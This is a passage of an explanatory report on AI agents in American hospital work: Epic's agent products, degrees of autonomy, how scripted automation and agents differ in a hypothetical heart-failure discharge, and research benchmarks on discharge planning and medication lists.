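# AI agents that plan and carry out hospital work: discharge, scheduling, documentation and oversight

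## What is a clinical AI agent, and what hospital work is it given?

A clinical AI agent is a program that receives a goal, such as getting a patient ready to go home, and chooses and carries out the steps itself. Older hospital software follows steps that people fixed in advance. Sean McGunigal, director of AI at the hospital record software company Epic, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Epic is building AI agents into its EHR* that rather than coding the steps of a workflow, "we instead give an agent a purpose."

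By late 2026, several American health systems were using products that their makers call agents. In the deployments that Epic and the hospitals have described, the agents mostly summarize charts for staff to read. The work that takes effect without an employee's approval is mostly booking appointments and answering patients' questions.

### The software underneath

The electronic health record, or EHR, is the software that holds patients' charts. Hospital staff also do much of their work in it, including ordering drugs and scans, booking appointments and writing notes. An agent needs access to the EHR to do hospital work, and in the United States that EHR is often made by Epic. The company has 43.7% of the acute-care market and claims more than 3,700 hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*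 (2026), so its product decisions determine much of what American hospitals can try.

Other software usually reads and writes health records through FHIR, a standard format and interface. FHIR divides a chart into typed pieces, such as a patient, a prescription or an appointment, which a program requests or submits one at a time. In an older count, the EHR maker Epic listed 450 FHIR interfaces covering 55 of these types. If an EHR maker offers no interface for a task, an agent cannot do it through FHIR.

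An agent chooses its actions using a language model, which is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model can read a chart and answer questions about it, but on its own it produces only text, so it needs tools to do anything else. A tool call is a request to other software for one action, such as fetching the latest potassium result, listing Thursday's open slots, or creating an order for a walker. The model writes the request in a set format, the other software executes it and returns the result, and the model chooses the next call. This repeats until the model signals that the goal is met.

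The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and limits. Two hospitals can run the same model but have agents that can do quite different things, because one harness offers only tools that read. Write access is permission to change the record or send something. An agent that misreads a chart can produce a bad summary without write access, but with it, the same mistake can lead to a wrong order or a message to a patient.

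### Discharge, scheduling and documentation

Discharge is the clearest example of hospital work with many steps. Staff compare the medicines the patient took at home with those the ward started, and decide which ones to continue. They book the follow-up visit, order the home oxygen or the hospital bed, arrange a ride, and teach the patient which symptoms should bring them back. These steps depend on one another. The oxygen has to arrive before the patient does, and the teaching is wrong if the medicine list changes an hour later. Different people also handle them. Anthropic's *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic* includes his estimate that care running from the emergency department through the back office to the patient's home involves over a hundred handoffs between individuals. That is an executive's round number from an interview published by an AI company, but it seems plausible.

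A 10-day stay at Houston Methodist, a Texas health system, produces about 3,000 pages of records. Reading them all at two minutes a page would take 100 hours, so whoever prepares the discharge reads only a selection, and a medicine that the ward stopped for good reason can end up back on the patient's medication list by mistake.

Scheduling a routine check-up takes little more than one step, but a specialist visit may first need a referral from another doctor and then the insurer's agreement to pay, known as prior authorization. An infusion, in which a patient receives a drug by drip, needs a chair, a nurse, recent lab results and a pharmacy that has the drug ready on time. If the insurer refuses or the lab result comes back abnormal, the booking has to start over.

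Documentation covers notes, summaries and letters. The writer gathers facts from scattered places, decides what matters to a particular reader, and produces a text that the next clinician will rely on. For example, a tool at Duke's health innovation institute (DIHI) collects what the chart holds on a patient's social needs, such as food or housing, and writes a structured note at discharge. DIHI (2026) reports that between November 2025 and the summer of 2026, the tool generated notes for 13,491 hospitalizations and saved the team that follows patients home an estimated 975 hours a year, or about 19 a week. Clinicians graded the notes above 4.75 out of 5, but those grades measure the writing, not whether more patients got help with food or housing. As DIHI describes it, the tool runs at a fixed moment and produces a fixed kind of note, so it is closer to scripted automation that uses a language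 model than to an agent.

### Three degrees of autonomy

Vendors use the word "agent" for products with very different powers. In practice, these products differ in what must happen before the model's output affects a patient or a record. In the three main arrangements, the software drafts text, proposes actions for sign-off, or acts alone.

Drafting is the most common task. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, Epic's software drafts the note that explains a test result to a patient, and the clinician reviews and edits it. NENIC (2026), a nursing informatics group, presented a similar nursing project in April 2026. Its software writes a summary at the end of each shift, with citations to the chart, but does not file it. A task reminds the nurse to review the note, and the nurse remains its author. The tool launched in more than 40 hospitals in January 2025.

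Summaries that staff only read also belong to this degree, but staff don't approve them as they do draft notes. A nurse reads the summary and continues working, so an omission directly affects what the nurse does next.

An agent at the second degree prepares an action, which takes effect after a clinician's approval, or sign-off. Oracle Health, another EHR maker, announced such a product in February 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*, the software listens to the visit, picks out the next steps that doctor and patient discuss, and drafts the orders for the physician to approve. Epic's billing software does something similar when it prepares answers for insurers. Staff at Summit Health accept 92% of those answers without edits, by Epic's figures in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI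 agents* (2026). The rate could be high because the answers are excellent or because staff have stopped checking them.

At the third degree, the agent itself takes the terminal action, the step that commits a task, such as booking, submitting or signing. Scheduling has gone furthest in this direction. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic unveils AI-powered scheduling tool for patients* reported that in May 2026 Epic launched a feature that lets patients book by texting with an AI assistant, without logging in to a portal or waiting on hold. Epic said that some health systems were already using it but did not name them. In a related use, patients of Ochsner Health in Louisiana had rescheduled more than 14,900 appointments with Epic's assistant by March 2026, which Epic says saved almost 750 hours of staff time, or about three minutes per appointment. The patient still picks the time in these cases,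 so "alone" means without an employee. Other companies, including Amazon, sell agents that answer the telephone. AHA's *Amazon Introduces Agentic AI for Health Care Providers* (2026) describes Amazon's agent as passing a call to staff when it determines that a person should step in.

The degree of autonomy describes each action rather than the whole product. The same agent may read charts freely, propose a change of medicine to a pharmacist, and send an appointment reminder without anyone checking it. Autonomy alone doesn't determine how dangerous an action is. Wrongly moving a check-up wastes some of a patient's time, and staff can usually move it back. A wrong summary of a patient's allergies can do far more harm, even though the software that wrote it had no power to change anything.

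### What hospitals were using by late 2026

Epic groups its AI under three names: Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients, and Penny for billing and insurers. In March 2026 it announced Agent Factory, a platform on which a health system can build, run and monitor its own agents without writing code. A hospital can use one of about 120 ready-made features, adapt one with local policies, or build a new one. Early adopters had the platform in 2026, and Epic plans to make it widely available in 2027.

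The two best-described adopters are Advocate Health, a system of 69 hospitals, and ECU Health, which runs nine in North Carolina. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026), published in July, says Advocate is "live with autonomous agents" in inpatient pharmacy and in preparing charts for infusions. According to HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026), the pharmacy agent reviews a patient's history, medicines and progress notes and drafts a short summary, which the pharmacist uses when verifying an order. "Autonomous" seems to mean that the agent gathers the material unprompted, since the pharmacist still makes the decision. Advocate's other agents automate parts of infusion scheduling and of the messages that patients receive before treatment. These may well do more than draft, but HLTH, a conference company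 summarizing another outlet's story, does not say whether staff approve the bookings and messages first.

Both of ECU's agents write summaries. One writes them for nurses in the transfer center, who handle requests to move patients between hospitals. The other writes them for case managers preparing for daily rounds, where a team discusses what is keeping each patient in the hospital. Users complained at launch that the discharge summaries were too long, and satisfaction improved substantially after ECU changed the agent's instructions. According to these accounts, neither agent plans a discharge or arranges any part of one; the case manager makes the arrangements after reading the summary.

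ECU reportedly saves about 20 hours of chart review a week, but accounts disagree about which tool is responsible. Epic's July page credits the discharge tool, while HLTH and Fierce Healthcare, which cites Epic for the figure, credit the transfer-center agent. Twenty hours is half of one full-time job, a small gain for a system of nine hospitals. ECU also reported no hallucinations (statements the model made up) since the transfer-center agent went live. The reliability of that claim depends on how well the agent's output was checked, and nurses who no longer search the chart have one less chance to catch an error.

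Advocate's representative, Crowder, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *How a 69-hospital system approaches AI* that an agent might take over three or four of 20 things an employee does. He expects AI to eventually order medications and adjust doses automatically, which would be the third degree applied to treatment. The accounts of Advocate's current agents describe nothing close to that.

Software that summarizes and drafts has spread quickly through American hospitals, but software that pursues a goal over many steps remains rare. In March 2026 Epic said that more than 85% of its customers use its AI, and by August more than 300 health systems had its chart summaries. In *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI*, McHugh and Higley (2026), consultants at the firm BRG, put the share of health systems that have deployed agentic AI at 3%. That figure is rough and must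 depend heavily on what counts as agentic.

EHR vendors disagree about how quickly hospitals should adopt agents. Adam Farren, who heads Canvas Medical, a competitor of Epic, said in MedCity News' *Epic Is Letting Health Systems Build Their Own Agents* that hospitals are not ready for agents that run whole workflows and should first show results with narrow ones, which leave less room for error. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Advocate and ECU have in effect followed his advice. Epic's head of research and development, Seth Howard, argued in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's Seth Howard on leadership changes and the company's vision* that early adopters have to test agents in live care because a laboratory cannot reproduce what happens with real patients and clinicians. That is true, but it also means that hospitals learn partly by trying agents on patients.

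Epic plans for its agents to do much more than write summaries. On October 21, 2026, Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, reported a capability that lets Epic's agents, and those that hospitals build in Agent Factory, look things up and perform tasks in other companies' software. The word "launches" overstates how available this is. Epic (2026) writes that Connectors "will let Epic find information and complete tasks in other apps," and developers can't begin distributing ready-made connectors through Epic's marketplace until March 2027. Connectors could matter a great deal for discharge, because equipment suppliers and transport firms keep their bookings outside the EHR. There is no measured use to report yet.

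Deans (2026), in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*, reported from a November 18 conference session that Epic also intends to let outside agents connect to its software, on the same 2027 timetable. They would use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI applications to data and tools. Antonia Papajani, who manages Epic's relations with outside developers, gave no month and did not specify which functions the connection would expose. Brendan Keeler of the consultancy HTD Health raised this issue, saying "MCP is just an API," meaning one more interface between programs, with whatever gaps the EHR maker leaves in it. Where a function is missing, developers sometimes have their software operate the screens as a human user would. Howard replied that direct connections are faster and cheaper to run, but that does not answer Keeler's objection,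 because someone else must still place the order if the connection doesn't support it.

OpenAI already publishes instructions for connecting ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex to a hospital's Epic system. It advises administrators to start in a non-production environment, separate from the live system, before setting up the real connection. Users then link their own Epic accounts.

Diaz (2026), in *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*, reported in October that Epic is also considering agents for routine visits to reduce appointment delays while staff are short. These agents are not yet a product. The closest tool in use is Ergo Visit, which compiles a patient's information and guides the clinician through an outpatient appointment. Hughes (2026), in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*, reported in August that one health system, Ochsner, and five physicians elsewhere were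 using it. A clinician still sees the patient in each of those visits.

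## How does an agent that makes its own plan differ from scripted automation?

Scripted automation follows steps that people fixed in advance, while an agent chooses each step as it works. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, makes the same distinction among systems that use a language model. It calls a system an agent only if the model directs its own process, and a workflow if the model and tools follow "predefined code paths."

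On an easy discharge, a script and an agent may take identical steps. The difference appears when something goes wrong.

### An invented patient, discharged by a script

A hypothetical 74-year-old woman with heart failure is due to go home on Friday with a new dose of a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys remove more water. She needs a blood test a week later because diuretics can upset potassium levels and kidney function. She also needs home oxygen and a clinic visit.

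A script for her discharge is a set of states and the permitted moves between them, which computer scientists call a finite-state machine. Its rule is q′ = δ(q, e), meaning that when event e happens in state q, the software moves to state q′. Here q might be "waiting for the oxygen supplier" and e "supplier confirms." δ is the complete list of moves, which people wrote before she was admitted.

Suppose her script starts when the doctor signs the discharge order. The software orders the blood test for the following Friday, sends the oxygen request and waits. If the supplier confirms by 2 p.m., it books the clinic visit and marks her ready to leave. Otherwise it puts an alert on the case manager's worklist and stops.

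On this Friday the supplier does not confirm. The script raises its alert at 2 p.m. and does nothing more. It has not placed a duplicate order or sent anyone false information, but the patient's oxygen depends on someone reading the alert. Staff who receive dozens of alerts that need no action learn to click past them, a problem clinicians call alert fatigue. If the case manager misses this one, the patient may spend the weekend on the ward, or a ride that someone booked separately may take her home without oxygen. She also has no clinic appointment, because the designer put that booking after the oxygen step for no good reason.

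The misplaced booking is a design error that is easy to find. Anyone reading the flowchart can see that the clinic visit depends on the oxygen, and a single test in which the supplier doesn't reply would expose the problem. Software can do some of this checking. *PathWISE* (2026) describes a system that turns flowcharts for cancer care into running software. One of its stages is an ordinary program, with no language model, that follows and audits the chart's branches.

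Events that nobody listed are harder for a script to handle. If the supplier replies that it can deliver on Saturday morning, the script has no suitable response and may treat the message as a confirmation or a failure. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When OpenClaw Meets Hospital* that hospital software in general has this limit. It is reliable and easy to audit for the tasks its designers anticipated, but it cannot handle other tasks, many of which arise from patients with unusual combinations of problems.

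### The same patient, discharged by an agent

Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, give a formal description of what an agent does in a health record. PhysicianBench is a set of 100 simulated physician tasks, of which the best model tested, GPT-5.5, fully completed 46% in a single attempt in May 2026. Its description is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to model a series of choices made with incomplete information. It has seven parts, written (S, A, T, O, Ω, I, C):

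- S is the set of possible states. A state is everything in the record at one moment, together with any files the agent has written.
- A is the set of actions, here 14 kinds of tool call. Nine search the record, four create something in it (a drug order, a request for a test or referral, an appointment or a message), and one writes a file.
- T is the transition rule, which determines how each call changes the record. A search leaves the record as it was, while a new order adds to it.
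- O is the set of observations, meaning what the calls return, such as a list of lab results or a confirmation that an order exists.
- Ω determines which part of the state the agent observes. The agent never sees the whole record, only the answers to its own queries.
- I is the instruction, which gives the goal in ordinary language along with the patient, the date and the documents to produce.
- C is the list of checkpoints that graders use to score the result.

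At turn t, the agent chooses a tool call aₜ from the instruction I and the earlier observations o₁, …, oₜ₋₁. It then receives observation oₜ, and the record moves to state sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ). This repeats until the agent gives a final answer or reaches the 100-step limit.

People wrote the script's rule, δ, line by line. For the agent, they write the instruction, choose the tools and build the harness, but the rule that selects each action, aₜ, comes from the model's training. The harness that Liu and colleagues built is only about 300 lines of code, and its standing instructions are general, such as to retrieve the relevant data before making a clinical decision.

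PhysicianBench simplifies hospital work by assuming that only the agent changes the record and that the same call in the same state always has the same effect. On a real ward, nurses and doctors change the record while the agent is working, and the oxygen supplier's stock isn't in the record. Something the agent read at turn 3 may be false by turn 20, and the agent will find out only if it checks again.

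Now suppose an agent receives the invented patient's case, with tools for using the record and contacting suppliers. It reads her diagnoses and medicines, orders the blood test, books the clinic visit and requests the oxygen. The next observation shows that the supplier has not confirmed the request. No preset list of steps covers this, so the model chooses its next tool call based on everything it has seen.

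If the agent chooses well, it looks up the hospital's other oxygen suppliers, finds one that can deliver that afternoon, cancels the original request and sends a new one with the paperwork the insurer requires. It then tells the case manager that the patient should not leave until the oxygen is in her home. This could take a few minutes, while a busy case manager might have needed the rest of the afternoon.

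The agent could also search the notes and find a line from last winter saying that the patient has oxygen at home. It concludes that the request was unnecessary, closes the oxygen task and marks her ready to leave. But the supplier took the equipment back in the spring, so she arrives home on Friday evening with no oxygen, even though every tool call succeeded and no alert appeared. The same note could mislead an experienced discharge nurse, but the nurse would probably ask the patient.

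### What counts as planning, and the designs in between

*Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviews 49 studies of healthcare agents and offers a usable three-level test of whether a system plans. Planning is fully present if the system builds a plan of several steps as it goes, compares alternatives or revises the plan, and selects suitable tools. It is partly present if the system breaks a task down or assigns roles but does not develop, compare or revise strategies. It is absent if the workflow is fixed or has only simple conditional branches.

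The script in the invented patient's case fails this test because "if the supplier confirms by 2 p.m." is a simple branch. An agent that listed the discharge tasks and then kept to its list regardless of the supplier would get the middle rating. The agent that found another supplier passes. The agent that trusted last winter's note also passes, because it too revised its plan when the supplier did not confirm, and the test does not measure how good a plan is.

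Researchers have used the word "agent" loosely. Vatsal and colleagues found no planning in about 45% of the systems they reviewed. About 86% gave a person no way to approve or redirect the work midway, and only about 4% had full procedures for recovering from errors. These were research systems published between October 2023 and June 2025, so the percentages don't describe the products on sale in late 2026.

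Many designs combine fixed steps with a language model. In the simplest, the sequence of steps is fixed and a model handles some of them. For the invented patient, a model could read the supplier's reply and label it as confirmed, refused or delayed, and ordinary code would then decide what to do. The software could then handle the Saturday delivery. A wrong label would still send the case down the wrong branch, but people would have designed and tested that branch.

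*Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) gives the model more freedom. Fixed code chooses the route by comparing a number with a threshold, and within each route the model can interpret the data and write an explanation. Supervised agents, as *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) describes them, have even more freedom because they plan the work and draft the orders, but they must pause until a clinician signs off.

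Yang and colleagues propose that a hospital agent make its own plans using only modules that people have audited. The operating system would block everything else, which is a stronger guarantee than instructing the model, because a model can fail to follow instructions. But a plan built from audited modules can still be wrong for the patient, and Yang and colleagues have tested only how their design finds information in old records, not the plans it makes.

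| | Script | Fixed pipeline with model steps | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step | The designer, in advance | The designer, though a model's output may select the branch | The model, during the run |
| If the oxygen supplier doesn't confirm | Raises an alert and stops | Follows a prepared branch, perhaps with a message the model wrote | Does whatever the model chooses, within its permissions |
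| What testers can cover | Every path, if the script is small | Every path, but only a sample of the model's outputs | A sample of runs |
| Typical failure | Stops, or applies a rule that doesn't fit | Takes the wrong branch after a misreading | Completes a plausible plan that is wrong |

*Progressive Crystallization* (2026), a paper on running computer systems, puts rough numbers on a similar scale. It rates scripts as 100% deterministic (the same input always leads to the same steps), hybrids as about 90% and agents as about 50%. These percentages are best read as a ranking. A script uses no tokens, the word fragments that language models process, while an agent uses 10,000 to 50,000.

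### What changes for safety

A script with five yes-or-no branches has at most 32 paths, and a tester can run them all in a morning. In PhysicianBench, an agent makes an average of 27 tool calls per task, choosing each from 14 tools, which allows 14²⁷ or about 9 × 10³⁰ sequences, before counting the inputs it fills in for each call. Nearly all of these sequences are nonsense that no competent model would produce, but nobody can list the sensible ones in advance, so testers have to rely on a sample.

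Testing an agent on a sample of cases can miss rare failures. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one discharge out of 1,000, a test on 300 independent cases will contain no such mistake about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). Scripts can have rare failures too, but a person can sometimes find those by reading the code.

An agent may also handle the same case differently the second time. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this with six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model attempted 19 simulated office tasks ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so any variation came from the models. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the changes needed to turn one sequence of tools into the other, divided that by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1, so identical sequences score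 1. The average was 0.87, with 0.91 for scheduling tasks and 0.79 for deliberately vague requests. Vague requests, such as "get her ready for Friday", are common in hospitals.

The details inside the calls, such as search terms and dates, varied more and scored 0.69 on a similar scale. Yagubyan found that this variation did not predict failure and called it benign, since much of it was in wording or format. That is reassuring for calendar entries, but none of the tasks involved prescribing, where the details include the dose. Variation in the sequence of tools did predict failure. When the sequence was stable, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% when it was not.

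*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports a similar pattern from 8,000 runs in February. Given identical inputs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced an average of 2.3 different action sequences per task and Llama 3.1 70B produced 4.2. In 61 pairings of a model with a hard task, the model behaved consistently, but its answers were wrong in 52 of them. Hospitals therefore can't use agreement between repeated runs as proof that a plan is sound.

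Newer models have since overtaken all of these and may well be more consistent, but that shouldn't be assumed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They also point out that engineers expect flight software and nuclear reactor protection systems to respond the same way every time, because a good average is little use if nobody can predict how the system will respond in a given case.

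Variation also makes failures harder to investigate. If a script sends a patient home without oxygen, an engineer can usually reproduce the error by running the case again. An agent might handle the same case correctly the second time, so the investigation depends on a log of the original run. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* warns that systems with many tools often lack a record connecting all the steps. The PhysicianBench harness avoids this problem by saving every response, tool call and result, and hospitals should require the same of the agents they use.

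Errors are also less likely to stop an agent. When a step in a script fails, the software normally halts or follows a branch that someone prepared. The PhysicianBench harness instead turns the error into a message and passes it to the model, which can try something else. It ends the run early only in certain cases, such as when the same tool returns the same error five times in a row or the agent goes 15 steps without making a new call. Letting the agent continue is sensible, because a mistyped code or a brief network fault shouldn't end a discharge. But these safeguards detect agents that are stuck, so they would have missed the one that relied on last winter's note, because its calls kept succeeding.

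*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, a July 2026 article by Dinc and Ardic, argues that medical agents often fail because of how they carry out the work. For example, they may stop too early, use an unsuitable tool or fail to report an ambiguity. These failures don't necessarily produce an error message. The article suggests monitoring unusual patterns of action, the number of alerts and how often staff override them. The alert and override figures would be just as useful for scripts.

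Finally, nobody at the hospital chose the agent's harmful step, which was to close an oxygen task on the evidence of an old note. In the scripted version, a designer put the clinic booking after the oxygen request, and can correct that order for every later patient once someone notices the problem. The hospital could instruct the agent to check with the supplier, which would make its mistake less likely but would not rule it out. It could also remove the agent's permission to close oxygen tasks, which would prevent that particular mistake but leave others that nobody has thought of. Liability is also harder to decide when the people who set up the agent did not choose the step it took.

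### A script and an agent on the same task

Scripts do well when the work is predictable. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a script and an agent fetched real mammogram and breast ultrasound reports from the website of a laboratory in Brazil. Both programs handled the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small model that was already old when the results appeared in November 2026.

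The script found all 142 reports that it should have found, and the agent found 137. The script also downloaded five documents that it shouldn't have, compared with 11 for the agent. It took 16 seconds per patient against the agent's 207, and cost 3 cents per report against 19. The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, although neither the patients nor the website had changed. (Schulz and colleagues also state that both programs achieved complete downloads for every registered patient, which is hard to reconcile with the five missing reports.)

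The logs showed why the script had saved the wrong documents. It sometimes selected the largest frame on the web page, which did not always contain the report, or tried to read a frame that was still loading. The researchers corrected the rule and did not see the fault again. But they could not explain why the agent did better in its second round, and left that to future work.

The main argument for agents is that they may cope better when a website's layout changes. Scripts tend to break and need repair, whereas an agent may be able to find a button that has moved. Schulz and colleagues could not test this advantage because the website's layout stayed the same throughout their trial. Their system also combined an agent with fixed code, which filtered the exams, captured the reports and checked for duplicates. An agent with more freedom might have done worse, and a stronger model would probably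 have done better.

Developers' guides favor scripts for predictable work. Anthropic recommends the simplest design that works, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells developers to start with workflows and use agents only when a task requires decisions along the way. A language model can still help build the script. *Compiled AI* (2026) proposes having a model write the workflow's code once, then putting the code through a series of tests and running it without the model. Its examples of suitable work include prior authorization and clinical document processing. *Progressive Crystallization* instead lets agents work out how to do a job, then converts their successful runs into fixed workflows.

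Discharge can involve both scripts and agents. For the invented patient, the blood test and the clinic visit follow rules that a hospital can write down, so a script could order and book them before anyone contacts the oxygen supplier. An agent could save significant time in finding another supplier late on a Friday. The hospital could give the agent only that task and use fixed code to prevent the patient from being marked ready for discharge until a supplier confirms delivery.

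## How does an agent plan a discharge?

In published research, AI plans a discharge by reading the patient's record and listing what has to happen. The most fully described example is Planner–Auditor, a research system from January 2026 in which a language model drafts the plan and an ordinary program checks it. Staff would still have to book the appointments and order the equipment.

*Serialisation Strategy Matters* (Pator, 2026) cites the system as evidence that such software can cover the necessary tasks if fixed rules check its plans. In a simulation on the records of 50 past patients, the share of plans with all four required parts rose from 32% to 86%, which is a large gain, though the measure is narrow.

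### From the record to a plan

Planner–Auditor works in six steps:

1. It fetches the record. Given a patient's identifier, the software uses FHIR to request diagnoses, prescriptions, recent test results, procedures and hospital stays. In the simulation these came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of real hospital records without the patients' names.
2. It summarizes the record by template. Fixed code turns the data into text, so no language model can invent a drug or drop a diagnosis at this stage. The software can also add passages from clinical guidelines, if someone has loaded them.
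3. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes the plan as a structured list of actions. Each action has a type, details and a deadline in hours. The four types are follow-up appointments, medication reconciliation (checking the patient's old and new medicines against each other), patient education and symptom monitoring. Each plan also carries a confidence between 0 and 1.
4. The auditor, a program with no language model, checks that the plan contains all four types. It also tracks whether confidence matches results and whether the mix of actions is shifting from patient to patient. It logs a pass or a fail but does not block the plan.
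5. The model revises. With this option on, it can run again with the patient's summary and its own earlier draft.
6. The software stores confident failures. If a plan has a confidence of at least 0.8 but lacks a required type, the case goes into a buffer, and a later run tries it again.

People set the order of Planner–Auditor's steps, though its designers call it an agent. By the test of Vatsal and colleagues, it falls short of full planning because GPT-4o-mini revises its plans but never selects a tool. It could not have searched for another oxygen supplier, as the agent in the invented heart-failure case did.

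### Incomplete plans with high confidence

A plan's coverage is 1 if it contains all four types of action and 0 otherwise, so a plan with three types scores the same as an empty one. The coverage rate is the average coverage over all patients.

The designers used two measures of calibration, meaning how closely the stated confidence matches how often the plan is complete. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the two:

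Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in plan i, and yᵢ is its coverage, which is 1 if the plan is complete and 0 if it isn't. A lower score is better. At a confidence of 0.9, a complete plan adds 0.01 to the sum and an incomplete one adds 0.81.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the plans into ten bins by confidence and compares each bin's confidence with the share of its plans that were complete. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more plans:

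ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

In this formula, n_b is the number of plans in bin b, acc_b is the share of those plans that were complete, and conf_b is the midpoint of the bin.

| Version | Plans | Coverage | Mean confidence | Brier score | ECE | Confident failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt (baseline) | 50 | 32% | 0.881 | 0.544 | 0.564 | 66% |
| Stored context | 50 | 52% | 0.872 | 0.382 | 0.356 | 46% |
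| Self-revision | 50 | 86% | 0.864 | 0.126 | 0.062 | 14% |
| Stored context and self-revision | 50 | 86% | 0.875 | 0.123 | 0.034 | 14% |
| Replay of stored failures | 7 | 100% | 0.871 | 0.017 | 0.107 | 0% |

The baseline was overconfident. Its mean confidence was 0.881 and its coverage was 0.32, a gap of 0.561. This is close to the reported expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.564, as it should be, because when confidence is too high in every bin, the average of the gaps equals the gap between the averages. The small difference comes from using the bins' midpoints. The baseline's Brier score of 0.544 was also poor, since a planner that set its confidence at 0.5 for every patient would score 0.25.

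Self-revision hardly changed the model's reported confidence, which went from 0.881 to 0.864. Calibration improved because more of the plans were complete, which brought the share of complete plans closer to that confidence.

The designers suggest sending a failed plan to a person if its confidence score is low, and back to the model for another try if the score is high. But every plan that failed the audit had high confidence, including all 33 in the baseline and all seven after self-revision, so none would have gone to a person for review under this rule.

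The published tables differ by one plan. Coverage of 32% means that 16 of the 50 plans were complete, but the safety results table lists 17 passes and 33 failures. The version with stored context has the same discrepancy, with 26 complete plans but 27 passes. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusions, though the ECE is more consistent with 16 than with 17.

Most of the baseline's omissions were in education and monitoring, each of which it included in only 54% of plans, compared with 96% for follow-up and 80% for medicines. After self-revision, 100% of plans included follow-up, 98% medicines, 94% education and 88% monitoring. The extra pass added about two seconds per patient, which is negligible for a discharge that takes hours to arrange.

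### What a complete plan can still get wrong

The auditor checks that a category is present, not that its content is right. For the heart-failure patient, a plan to continue her old diuretic dose would count as medication reconciliation and pass. A plan that never mentions her home oxygen would also pass, because the four categories don't include equipment. They also don't include transport or a place in a nursing home, and a problem with any of these three can keep a patient in the hospital.

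Self-revision also targets the same kind of completeness that the auditor scores, so the score was likely to rise. A form with four mandatory fields would reach 100% on the first attempt. The result shows that GPT-4o-mini usually fills in a missing category when it revises a plan. It does not show whether the additions would help a patient, and the designers acknowledge that they did not measure the quality of the plans' content.

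Some evidence suggests that completeness is a poor substitute for clinical judgment. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Healink, a system of several cooperating agents that answers patients' questions after treatment, on 400 past questions from Chinese clinics and hospitals. Physicians reviewed replies to 85 of the questions without knowing who or what had written them. The language model that graded the replies gave higher scores to fluent answers with broad coverage, while the physicians cared more about safety, brevity and advice that a patient could act on.

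Those physicians rated Healink's replies above the ones doctors had actually sent, but the doctors had been handling 40 to 60 inquiries per shift. Also, 60 of the 85 questions came from pediatrics or child health, which is quite different from planning the discharge of an old woman going home with oxygen.

Replay's perfect score is based on only seven cases. If each retry had the same 86% chance of success as self-revision, all seven would still pass about 35% of the time (0.86⁷ ≈ 0.35). GPT-4o-mini was also a small, old model by January 2026. Current models probably leave out fewer categories on the first attempt, so they would gain less from revision.

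Finally, nobody carried out any of the plans. The patients had already left the hospital, so the plans were never tested against problems such as a full clinic or a supplier that doesn't answer. *Optimizing Hospital Discharge Planning*, a field study from Germany by Sadel, Grant and colleagues, attributes much of the difficulty of discharge planning to organizational constraints and coordination between professions. A model given only the chart will miss most of these difficulties.

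### Listing the medicines

Pator looks closely at one part of the discharge plan, medication reconciliation, which starts from a correct list of what the patient takes now. Pator cites research that found discrepancies in over 60% of patients moving between care settings.

The test used 200 synthetic patients and five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model had to list each patient's active medicines from their prescriptions, once in each of four formats (raw FHIR data, a table, plain sentences and a timeline), for 4,000 runs in total. Pator scored precision, the share of listed medicines that were active, and recall, the share of active medicines that the model listed. F1 combines the two into a score from 0 to 1.

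The effect of the format varied by model. Mistral-7B, a small model, scored 0.72 on raw data and 0.91 on sentences that listed active medicines first, under their own heading. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the five models, did best on raw data, scoring 0.996 and producing a perfect list for 196 patients. On the timeline, its score fell to 0.874, with zero for 25 patients. BioMistral-7B, trained on medical papers but not to follow instructions, produced nothing usable in any format.

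The models were more likely to miss a medicine than to invent one. Pator reports that precision exceeded recall in all 20 combinations of model and format, but the published results show this in only 15. The other five are ties, including four in which BioMistral scored zero on both measures. Smaller models missed many more medicines when a patient had more than about seven to ten, and an accurate list matters most for these patients.

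A hospital wouldn't need a language model for this task, because the correct answer was every prescription that the record marked "active", and a line of ordinary code can select those without error. Planner–Auditor's template does roughly this, which is one of the better features of its design. Neither study tested the difficult part of reconciliation, which comes afterwards, when someone has to find out whether the patient really takes those drugs and decide which ones to stop.

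### Teaching the patient

Even a correct plan can fail if the patient doesn't understand it. The benchmark *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight language models as discharge teachers. The models held conversations but could not change records.

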